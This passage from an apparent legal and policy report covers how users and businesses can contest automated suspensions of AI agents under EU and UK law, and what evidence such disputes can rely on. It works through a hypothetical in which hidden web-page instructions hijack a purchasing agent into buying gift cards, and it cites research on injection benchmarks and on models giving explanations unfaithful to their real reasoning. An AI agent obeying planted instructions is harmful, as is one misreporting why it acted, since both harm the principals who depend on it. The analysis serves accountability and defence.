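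So a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. If one person confirms 200 suspensions an hour, each gets 18 seconds, which is barely enough to read the score. The employee needs the authority to reject the software's conclusion, the knowledge to judge it and time to look at the evidence behind it. If the platform locks the tutor out at night and a competent employee reviews her case only the next morning, the original suspension was still solely automated.

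If a competent employee actually makes the decision before the suspension starts, Article 22 no longer applies, and the tutor loses the right to contest the decision under that article, even though the employee may have made the same mistake as the software. The law treats human involvement as a protection in itself, but it is only a partial one.

The tutor should easily satisfy the last element, because the suspension cuts off her income. The GDPR's preamble gives automated recruitment and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of decisions that count. A single refused request is clearly too minor. Google's suspensions in February would have qualified in some cases but not others, since a developer who earned a living with Antigravity had a much better argument than a hobbyist who missed a weekend of coding. Courts have not settled how long a temporary block must last before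 it becomes significant. A sensible test would consider the block's timing as well as its length, because two days in exam season could cost a tutor more than two weeks in August.

### Exceptions and safeguards

A decision that meets every element is still lawful if the company shows that it is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises it, or that the person has explicitly consented.

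The platform would probably rely on the contract, and might argue that it can't keep fraud off its service unless software acts at three in the morning. That is a good argument for holding payments or slowing the agent's messages, but a weaker one for locking the tutor out of her bookings. European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would also work. Consent is a poor alternative because ticking a box to accept the terms of service is unlikely to count as explicit consent to automated suspensions, and the tutor could not have used the platform without ticking it.

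A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the tutor's case, someone with the power to lift the suspension has to read her account of results night and decide again. A form with a checkbox but no field for an explanation, like the one a Google user described, would not let her express her view. If the company relies on a statute instead, these safeguards do not apply automatically, but the statute must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

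The safeguards have limits. Article 22 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", the company that decides how to use the data, so the reviewer can be one of that company's own employees. The article doesn't lift the suspension during the review. The review's value also depends on whether the tutor knows what she has to respond to.

### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) sets out what a company has to tell the affected person. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her as a credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating, but the company claimed trade secrecy. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".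 The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the rating that had led the operator to refuse her.

An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, then declared the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing to it. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert. The expert concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores that the company had calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

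The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, includes "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about. However complex the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

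The tutor's case shows why. Suppose that the fraud company calculates her score as

$$s = 15 + 0.5m + 6n$$

Here $m$ is the number of messages in the busiest hour and $n$ is the number of new devices that logged in that week. With 140 messages and one new device, the score is 91. If the company sent her only the formula, she would not know what the letters stood for. It could instead tell her that her account sent 140 messages in an hour, that somebody logged in from a new device, and that she would have kept her account with 128 messages or fewer. She can answer that explanation, because the messages were replies to parents who had written first and the device was her new phone.

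The CJEU suggested that this kind of comparison, showing how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough in a profiling case. Like algorithmic recourse, the comparison doesn't help when the data is wrong. If the 140 messages came from somebody else's agent, the tutor needs to see the records. The judges pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles people to their personal data so they can check it.

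The words "actually applied" matter when a company sends standard explanations. Google's notice to Noah Dunnagan pointed to a different cause from the one Google later gave. That kind of answer to a formal Article 15 request would fall short. But the person asking can rarely tell whether an explanation is true. CK discovered the problem only because the score she received contradicted the refusal.

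The right to an explanation is secure only for decisions that Article 22 covers, which gives a company another reason to claim that a human was involved. Getting the explanation can also be slow. More than five years after a court ruled in CK's favour, she was still trying to get an explanation of why she was refused a €10 contract.

### Reasons that might help abusers

Enforcers often object, with some justification, that explaining a sanction teaches abusers how to avoid the next one. An abuser who learns that 128 messages would have been safe will stay just below that number next time.

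The problem grows when one person controls several accounts. In the tutor's example, the limit is 128 messages for an account with one new device and 140 for an account with none. Someone who learns both limits can work out the whole boundary between safe and suspended accounts. If a detector combined 20 signals in the same simple way, 20 exact limits could be enough to reconstruct it. Most real detectors are more complicated and would take more, but an abuser can use software to open many accounts.

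This argument only counts against giving exact answers, so the enforcer can still give reasons. It can decide how much to disclose by weighing how much the information would help an abuser against how much an honest person needs it.

| Information | Who should get it | What an abuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, the time and the act, such as 140 messages in an hour | Everyone the sanction affects, at once | Little, since abusers know what they did |
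| The data behind the score, and roughly what would have changed the result | Anyone who has proved control of the account | A vague idea of the limits, for the price of a verified account |
| Exact thresholds, weights and hidden signals | An outside reviewer, authority or court | Nothing, unless somebody leaks them |

The tutor could win with the information in the first two rows. She could explain results night about as well from "well over 100 messages an hour" as from the exact figure of 128.

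A case is harder when the detector relies on a small quirk in the software that criminals use, because an honest agent built on the same open-source library may share it. Criminals will remove the quirk within days if the enforcer describes it, but without a description the honest principal doesn't know what to rebut. A reviewer who knows about the quirk can help by asking which libraries the agent uses, without saying why.

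The Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides a legal basis for showing secrets only to the reviewer. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally barred access when this would compromise a trade secret, and repeated that a company can't use secrecy to withhold everything. The case concerned trade secrets and third parties' data, not evasion, but a detection method is often a trade secret too, so the same procedure should usually work.

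Disclosing the enforcer's evidence only to the reviewer has a serious drawback, because the one person who could correct it never sees it. A login from Romania looks suspicious until the tutor explains that she was there for a wedding. In litigation over trade secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets a court restrict documents and hearings to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers. An appeals body could adapt this compromise by admitting a lawyer or technical expert who acts for the principal and promises not to pass the details on. The expense would be reasonable for a firm that has lost 500 agents, but not for the owner of a suspended hobby account.

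Who reviews the secrets also matters, because the CJEU sends them to a public authority or a court. If an enforcer shows them only to its own appeals team, nobody outside the company has seen them, and the principal still has to trust the enforcer's account.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a fixed sequence of steps, beginning with a statement of reasons they don't have to request. It applies to services that carry or store users' information, and places more duties on those that do more with it. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store what users give them, to provide the statement of reasons. The appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which also publish that material to the public, and the law exempts most small firms from having to provide these appeals.

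Article 17 requires the host to tell the user what restriction it has imposed, how long it will last, and which facts and rule it relied on. The host must also say whether it used automated means and explain how to challenge the decision. The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible and clear enough for the user to bring a challenge. Google's February notices, which mentioned only a violation of its terms, would have been too vague.

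Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. If the complaint shows that the platform was wrong, the platform must reverse its original decision without undue delay. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 20 requires a human to be involved at the complaint stage even if a human made the original decision.

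A user who is still dissatisfied can choose an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the body decides in the user's favor, the platform must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding decision. The user can go to court at any point.

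Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop handling complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the total, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intentions. This will matter more as agents start to write appeals. If a firm with 500 agents files 40 complaints in a month and wins 30, the volume alone would not make it abusive. But someone whose agent appeals every refusal with invented facts could fairly lose the right to complain for a while.

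Few AI services fit clearly into these categories. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall within the DSA. The report's overview does not list them, so a suspended user can't tell from it whether the complaint rights apply. Under the legal definitions, a conversation that only the user can see is not published to anyone, but a page that the user shares publicly may be. An agent that only sends requests to a model through an API looks even less like a user of an online platform. A public registry such as ClawHub fits much better, because it stores other people's add-ons and offers them to the public. If the DSA applies, a developer whose add-on the registry has hidden should get a statement of reasons, and also an appeal unless the registry's operator is too small.

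Another gap in the DSA is that these rights apply only when the service objects to *information* that the user provided, because it is illegal or breaks the terms. Many sanctions on agents concern conduct instead. The tutoring platform publishes her profile, so it probably counts as an online platform under the DSA. If it suspended her because the messages looked like spam, she has a good claim. If it objected to the speed of the messages, her claim is debatable, and if it thought a thief had taken over the account, she may have no claim. Without a statement of reasons, she may not find out which reason applied. The Google users whose only offence was connecting through OpenClaw would have had the same difficulty.

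### Rules for businesses and platform workers

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 applies to the tutor because she sells lessons to parents through the platform, regardless of what she published. By the time a restriction or suspension takes effect, the platform must give her the specific facts and the rule it relied on. If it ends its service to her altogether, it must normally give 30 days' notice, with some exceptions, including for repeated violations. She must be able to clarify the facts through an internal complaint process, which all but small platforms must provide free of charge. If the platform then reverses its decision, it must reinstate her without undue delay and restore her access to her data.

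The Platform Work Directive goes further and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker also gets written reasons and can ask for a review. If the tutoring company organises her work rather than just listing her profile, its software should not have been able to suspend her by itself.

This is sometimes stricter than weighing the harms on each side would justify. If a thief had taken over the tutor's account and was collecting parents' payments, waiting for an employee to start work would be hard to defend. The platform could have staff on duty overnight, or let software hold suspicious payments for a few hours, as long as the hold hurts the tutor less than a suspension would.

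Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has done so, so a worker in a country that missed the deadline will struggle to enforce it against the platform.

The four laws also differ in how long they let someone wait.

| Law | Reasons | Answer to a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, within one month | One month, or three for complex requests |
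| Digital Services Act | When the restriction begins | No fixed limit for the platform; normally 90 days for the outside body |
| Platform-to-business regulation | When the restriction begins, or 30 days before full termination | A "reasonable" time |
| Platform Work Directive | By the day the decision takes effect | Two weeks |

If the tutor loses €100 a day, a platform that takes the full month the GDPR allows costs her about €3,000. The two-week limit in the directive for platform workers would reduce that to €1,400. It is the only firm limit that comes close to matching how fast a suspended agent's principal loses money, but most principals are not platform workers.

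### Changes in Britain and Brussels

A tutor in Leeds would have different rights. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone without proving that the decision was necessary for a contract or that the person consented, though stricter conditions apply when they use sensitive data such as health records. They still have to tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the Amsterdam court's approach. The change therefore removes the main argument against software making the decision at all, but takes little from someone who wants to appeal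 a suspension.

The EU is debating a smaller change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 to state when companies may use automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council, which represents the member states, removed these changes in its February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft*.

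The presidency of the Council of the EU soon revived part of the idea. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, it proposed keeping the article's structure as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but adding the point about necessity to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding text. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, took the same approach.

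Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council from the other side. He thought the clarification was the Commission's most useful change to Article 22 and regretted its removal from the binding text. He also objected that the Council would ask the European Data Protection Board to specify the criteria for such decisions. The Board is made up of the national authorities, and he thought their strict readings had made reform necessary.

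Under the recital, the tutor could no longer argue that the suspension was unnecessary simply because an employee could have made the decision. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result, and she could still argue that a hold on payments would have been enough.

The package's less prominent changes to access requests could matter as much. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That might have included a suspended user who asks for records to win an appeal. The Council's drafts instead require the company to demonstrate abusive intent. EDRi still sees a dangerous precedent and wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive in itself. That would help people challenging automatic sanctions, who often have to ask broadly because they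 don't know what information the software used.

The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that can't identify the person it relates to. A fraud company that receives only a coded account number could then argue that it owes the tutor nothing, even though she lost her account because of its score. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for coded data. But *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Council's text as containing a "relative definition" of personal data, so the question may not be settled.

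The package would affect business users more directly. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wants to repeal the platform-to-business regulation because the DSA has made it partly redundant. The part that is not redundant matters for AI agents because it covers suspensions for conduct. The DSA also has no equivalent of the regulation's 30 days' notice before termination.

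The Council of the EU has been more cautious. Its February *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would have kept the rules on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032, partly because the Platform Work Directive refers to them. In the April note, the presidency proposed amending the regulation instead of repealing it. Some articles, including those on contract terms and search rankings, would stay indefinitely, but the article on suspensions would not.

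None of this is law yet. Rijo reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after failing to adopt one two weeks earlier. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament also has a position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives February 2027 as the expected date for that. For now, the tutor can rely on Article 22 and the platform-to-business regulation as they stand.

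## What evidence can show that an agent was wrongly judged

The tutor in Ghent has a right to contest her suspension, but to win she must show what her agent did on results night, and other companies hold much of the proof. A dispute is even harder when the agent did cause harm. Suppose a furniture workshop in Gdańsk uses an AI agent to buy hinges and varnish through an online marketplace. One night the agent buys eleven gift cards worth €4,400 and has the codes sent to an email address that nobody at the workshop knows. The marketplace's software suspends the account for fraud. The workshop replies that an outsider hijacked the agent, which had visited a hardware review site with hidden instructions for purchasing agents to buy gift cards.

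### What each kind of record can prove

The marketplace's evidence starts with a flag, such as a fraud score of 94 out of 100. The score alone proves only that the software produced it. The raw signals behind it, such as login tokens, IP addresses and order times, can tie the orders to the workshop's account, but they don't show whether the agent, an employee or a thief was using the account. The marketplace holds these signals and could present only those that support its decision, so the workshop should ask for everything from that night. It should ask soon, because enforcers delete old records.

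The workshop holds the agent's action log, which is far more useful if it includes what the agent read as well as what it did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 184 failed agent runs whose logs contained only the agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong. In their own tests, an AI investigator found the decisive step in 30% of cases when it had complete records, but in only 17% when they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Without inputs, the workshop's log would lack the page with the hidden text, which is its whole defence.

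The workshop could also edit its log before handing it over. One protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Anyone who alters one entry has to recompute every later fingerprint. The workshop could do that unless it had already sent a recent fingerprint to somebody outside the dispute. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed the log afterwards, and the log could still contain a false entry written by faulty software.

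A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. Both sides may hold copies. If the workshop had signed an instruction allowing the agent to spend €500 a week on hardware, the instruction would help to show that the workshop never authorised the gift cards. The agent's own signature on the orders does not rule out hijacking or a stolen key, because a hijacked agent still signs with its valid key and a thief can use the same key. A valid signature also does not show that whoever gave the agent its permissions had the authority to do so, and Blycha and colleagues find the same gap in current protocols.

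A record of the agent's version shows what was running at the time of the incident. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" of tools, memory and other software. The record has to cover all three. The provider usually knows exactly which model answered, while the deployer knows the settings and tools. A product name alone may not identify the model, since providers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

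Receipts from third parties are harder for either side to forge. The payment network can confirm the time and amount of each purchase, but its record would look the same whether the workshop was the victim or the thief. The gift-card company may have a more useful record, showing which account redeemed the codes. It would seriously weaken the hijacking claim if that account belonged to the workshop's owner, while a stranger's account would make the claim more credible, although the stranger could be an accomplice.

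An independent laboratory could attack a copy of the agent with hidden instructions and report how often it followed them. Shi and DiFranzo mention two public benchmarks for this kind of attack, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. A good result suggests that the workshop chose a reasonably robust agent, but it does not show that the agent resisted this particular page. Deployers usually commission these tests themselves, so a reviewer should ask whether they commissioned any others and whether the laboratory tested the same version with the same permissions.

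If the workshop asks the agent why it bought the cards, the answer is the weakest evidence of all, because the model composes it afterwards from whatever text it still has, and a plausible reason may not be the cause. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving language models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models were then more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Hidden text on a web page could also dictate a false explanation. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may generate both the explanation and the check on its own work. An explanation can still be a useful lead, because if the agent mentions the review site, someone can look for the page.

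### What running the agent again can establish

Repeating the task once to see whether the agent buys gift cards again proves very little. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can behave differently on the same input. The provider may also have replaced the model since the original run. Whoever planted the hidden text may have removed it, or the site may show it only to visitors that look like AI agents.

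Repeated runs are much more informative if the agent's log contains the page exactly as the agent received it. Suppose an investigator runs the agent 50 times on that page and 50 times on a copy without the hidden text, and it buys gift cards in 20 of the first 50 runs and none of the second 50. This is strong evidence that the text can cause the purchase. It can't prove that the text did so on the night in question, but the workshop's account becomes convincing if the log also shows that the agent loaded the page just before the first order.

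A series of clean runs is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If an agent misbehaves in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that it behaves well in all of $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

After 50 clean runs, the agent's true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. An agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 orders would pass a 100-run test nine times out of ten, yet make about ten bad purchases in a year of 10,000 orders. A clean test therefore doesn't show that the workshop invented the hijacking, and the workshop can't use one to prove that its agent never does such things.

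Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to slight changes in the wording of a prompt, so a rerun with a tidied-up instruction may not test the agent's original behaviour. Saved copies of web pages and tool responses help only while the agent follows its original path. If it opens a different page on the third step, the investigator has no saved response and must stop or use the live web.

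Chen and colleagues tried a more targeted form of replay. An AI investigator picked out suspicious steps, restarted the system from there and checked what would have happened if something had been different. This raised the share of decisive steps it found from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small given that the researchers had a working copy of each system, which a marketplace reviewer would rarely have.

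### Finding the responsible agent or step

The workshop's "agent" may be several agents that separately search, pay and check orders. If they come from different companies, each company will want to know whose agent made the mistake.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure how well AI can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, which took 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them with the others.

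Their definition of a decisive error is precise. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2% correct, compared with about 12% for guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

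By late 2026, AI had become much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps which steps used information from earlier ones, follows suspicious steps forward to the failure, and assesses whether correcting each one would have prevented it. On the Who&When benchmark, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. That makes it a serious aid to investigators, but it would still point to the wrong step in nearly half of all disputes.

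Some reported scores are much higher because the failures are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, takes successful runs, inserts one error into each, and keeps those that then fail, so the faulty step is reliably known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact step in 90.86% of these cases. When they trained and tested the same method on naturally occurring failures, it found the exact step in 27.06%.

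In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found one reason for such gaps. In one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, inserting the error had the side effect that no reasoning text appeared after it. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the text said. Models trained on those cases scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning text after the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in a set of retail tasks, where always naming the last step was right in 96% of cases. If a marketplace relies on a failure attribution tool in an appeal, the reviewer should ask how it performed on natural failures, preferably ones that resemble the one in dispute.

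An accusation also has to identify the act as well as the agent, or the deployer cannot answer it. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

Experts don't always agree on which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked these steps and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. But *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.91 for runs from τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For coding runs about four times as long, the score was 0.67. Service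 agents work under written policies, which probably makes their mistakes easier to agree on. An enforcer with clear rules may therefore get more consistent verdicts than studies of open-ended research tasks suggest.

The definition of responsibility can also change which agent is blamed. Suppose the workshop's search agent treated the hidden text as true and its checking agent then approved the gift cards. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the search agent made the decisive error, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the purchase. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent if its job was to catch such orders, because the system could still have recovered until that agent approved the purchase. Both answers are sensible, but a reviewer could not determine from either one which company should lose access to the marketplace.

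Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out, but counts an agent's identical requests after the first as mistakes. An enforcer could apply the same distinction to a suspicious burst of traffic, since the enforcer's own broken service may have started the retries, even if a better agent would have stopped sooner.

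Automated attribution is more trustworthy across many cases than in a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, even though the methods performed poorly on individual logs. A provider could use them to find a faulty component behind hundreds of appeals, but should not reject one person's appeal based on their results alone.

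### The hijacked purchasing agent

The workshop has to decide what it is arguing, because each argument needs different evidence. It can argue that the agent did not place the orders, which would be the right argument if a thief had placed them with a stolen password. It can accept that the agent placed them but dispute the blame, on the grounds that the workshop took reasonable care. Or it can argue that the weakness is now fixed, so the marketplace can safely let the agent back in.

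| Argument | What the workshop should produce | What the marketplace should produce | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not do it | The full log for that night and a list of who held its passwords and keys | The login, device and token behind each order | Whether the workshop's agent broke the rule |
| It did, but the workshop took reasonable care | The page as the agent received it, the spending limits then in force, the agent's version, and any earlier warnings | Its security requirements, payment and delivery records, and similar orders from other accounts | Whether to treat the workshop as dishonest or careless |
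| The weakness is now fixed | The changes it made and tests of them, including a test on the saved page | The specific risk it thinks remains | Whether the agent can safely return |

The workshop admits that its agent placed the orders, so it can't make the first argument. To make the second, it needs to show that the hidden text existed, that the agent received it before buying anything, and that the orders matched the instructions in the text. Even then, the marketplace can reasonably reply that the workshop might have planted the text itself to create an alibi.

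The workshop will struggle to disprove this from its own records, but the marketplace may be able to settle the question in minutes by searching for other accounts that sent gift cards to the same email address. If twelve unrelated firms did so that week, the workshop was very likely a victim. If only the workshop did, that is only slight evidence against it, because an attacker may have succeeded just once. The gift-card company's redemption records would help in either case.

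The workshop may have been careless even though it was a victim. An agent that buys hinges has no need to buy gift cards, so if the marketplace offered a setting to block them, a careful deployer would probably have used it. The agent's provider may share the blame if it supplied the agent with unlimited spending switched on. A reviewer should judge the workshop by what a small business could reasonably have known before the attack.

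Even a careless deployer can make the third argument, because it concerns only future risk. The workshop could propose a €500 weekly limit and a ban on gift cards, both enforced by the marketplace, which would work even if another page fooled the agent. These limits would be more convincing than showing that the updated agent ignored the saved page in 300 runs, since that result is little evidence of how it would handle a differently worded attack. The workshop should also replace its keys, in case the attacker obtained them.

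Proving the third argument doesn't prove the second. If the marketplace reinstates the workshop because of the new limits but leaves "fraud" on its record, the next automated check may treat an honest business as a repeat offender.

### The teachers who could not check their scores

Each side in the workshop's case can examine at least some of the evidence, but public school teachers in Houston received ratings that neither they nor their employer could check. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated many of them with EVAAS, software owned by the company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands.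 The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

SAS refused to reveal its method even to the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that no teacher could reproduce one. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce one either, despite seeing much more of the code than a teacher would. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It said that changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter every other teacher's report.

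Judge Stephen Smith relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed by the time the controllers wanted their own tests, and an appeals court held that they had not received due process. They had been able to question the laboratory's director about its methods, but that could not show whether someone had mixed up the samples. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because nobody outside SAS could check their scores, whereas a second laboratory can check a urine sample. He rejected the district's trade secrets argument, writing that if a public agency bases such important decisions on secret algorithms, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

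The ruling was only a partial win for the teachers. Smith allowed their procedural claim to go to trial but dismissed the rest of the case, including the claim that the scores were too flawed to be a rational way to judge teachers. The district settled in October 2017, before any trial, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national parent of the Houston union, said in a statement that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

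Smith also called a score "accurate" if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data, and treated whether it measured good teaching as a separate question. Disputes about agents often confuse these two questions. The marketplace could prove that it had calculated the workshop's score of 94 correctly without proving that the workshop had committed fraud. If the marketplace deleted the raw signals during the appeal, the workshop would be in much the same position as the controllers in *Banks*, except that a private marketplace does not owe the workshop constitutional due process.

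### The presumption that computers work properly

Courts in England and Wales assume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system worked, but Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

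Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for challenging this presumption is low in principle, and that after a successful challenge, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it is sound. The Post Office cases showed how hard such a challenge can be in practice. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls, but the defendants could not inspect the system to find them. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, has argued that the defendants' failure to rebut the presumption is a reason to make the prosecution prove that its software is reliable.

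The presumption appears to remain in force. The UK government asked for views on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, and that Lord Arbuthnot expected the minister to change the court rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

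The practical case for keeping it is that, as the ministry warned, having to prove that every device works could slow down trials. Lord Arbuthnot answered with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. French law requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German law requires systems to pass formal tests, yet neither country's criminal courts have come to a halt.

One compromise would treat records differently from conclusions. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not information that a device only records. Under that approach, a reviewer could normally trust the marketplace's record of when an order arrived but would require proof that its fraud score indicated fraud. The distinction is not always clear. For example, Horizon's shortfalls looked like ordinary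 bookkeeping, although software had calculated them.

Private companies don't have to follow the English rule, but an appeals team that upholds every suspension the user can't disprove is applying a harsher version of it. Both sides in a dispute about an agent also usually rely on computers. If the reviewer presumed that the marketplace's detector and the workshop's log were both reliable, the two presumptions could cancel out. Baroness Kidron raised a more useful question in the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament, when she asked how anyone can challenge a faulty system without access to it.

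### Who must prove what, and how firmly

An appeals system could be unfair or easy to abuse if it put the whole burden of proof on one side. If the workshop had to prove its innocence, it would be in the same position as the Post Office defendants, because much of the evidence is on the marketplace's servers. If the marketplace had to disprove every possible hijacking, a dishonest deployer could delete its logs and falsely claim that a web page had hijacked its agent.

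It makes more sense to divide the burden. The marketplace should first prove that the orders happened and that they came from the workshop's account. The workshop should then explain what happened inside its agent, because it configured the agent and holds the log. This is similar to the rebuttable presumption of carelessness in *Barry v. Barchi*. If the workshop offers a specific explanation with some evidence, such as a saved page and a matching log entry, the marketplace should then have to show why the explanation is probably wrong. Merely asserting that somebody must have hacked the workshop would not be enough to shift the burden back.

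The standard of proof says how sure the reviewer has to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the sanction is right, $W$ the harm of keeping a wrong one and $H$ the harm of lifting a right one. Keeping the sanction does less expected harm when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+H}$$

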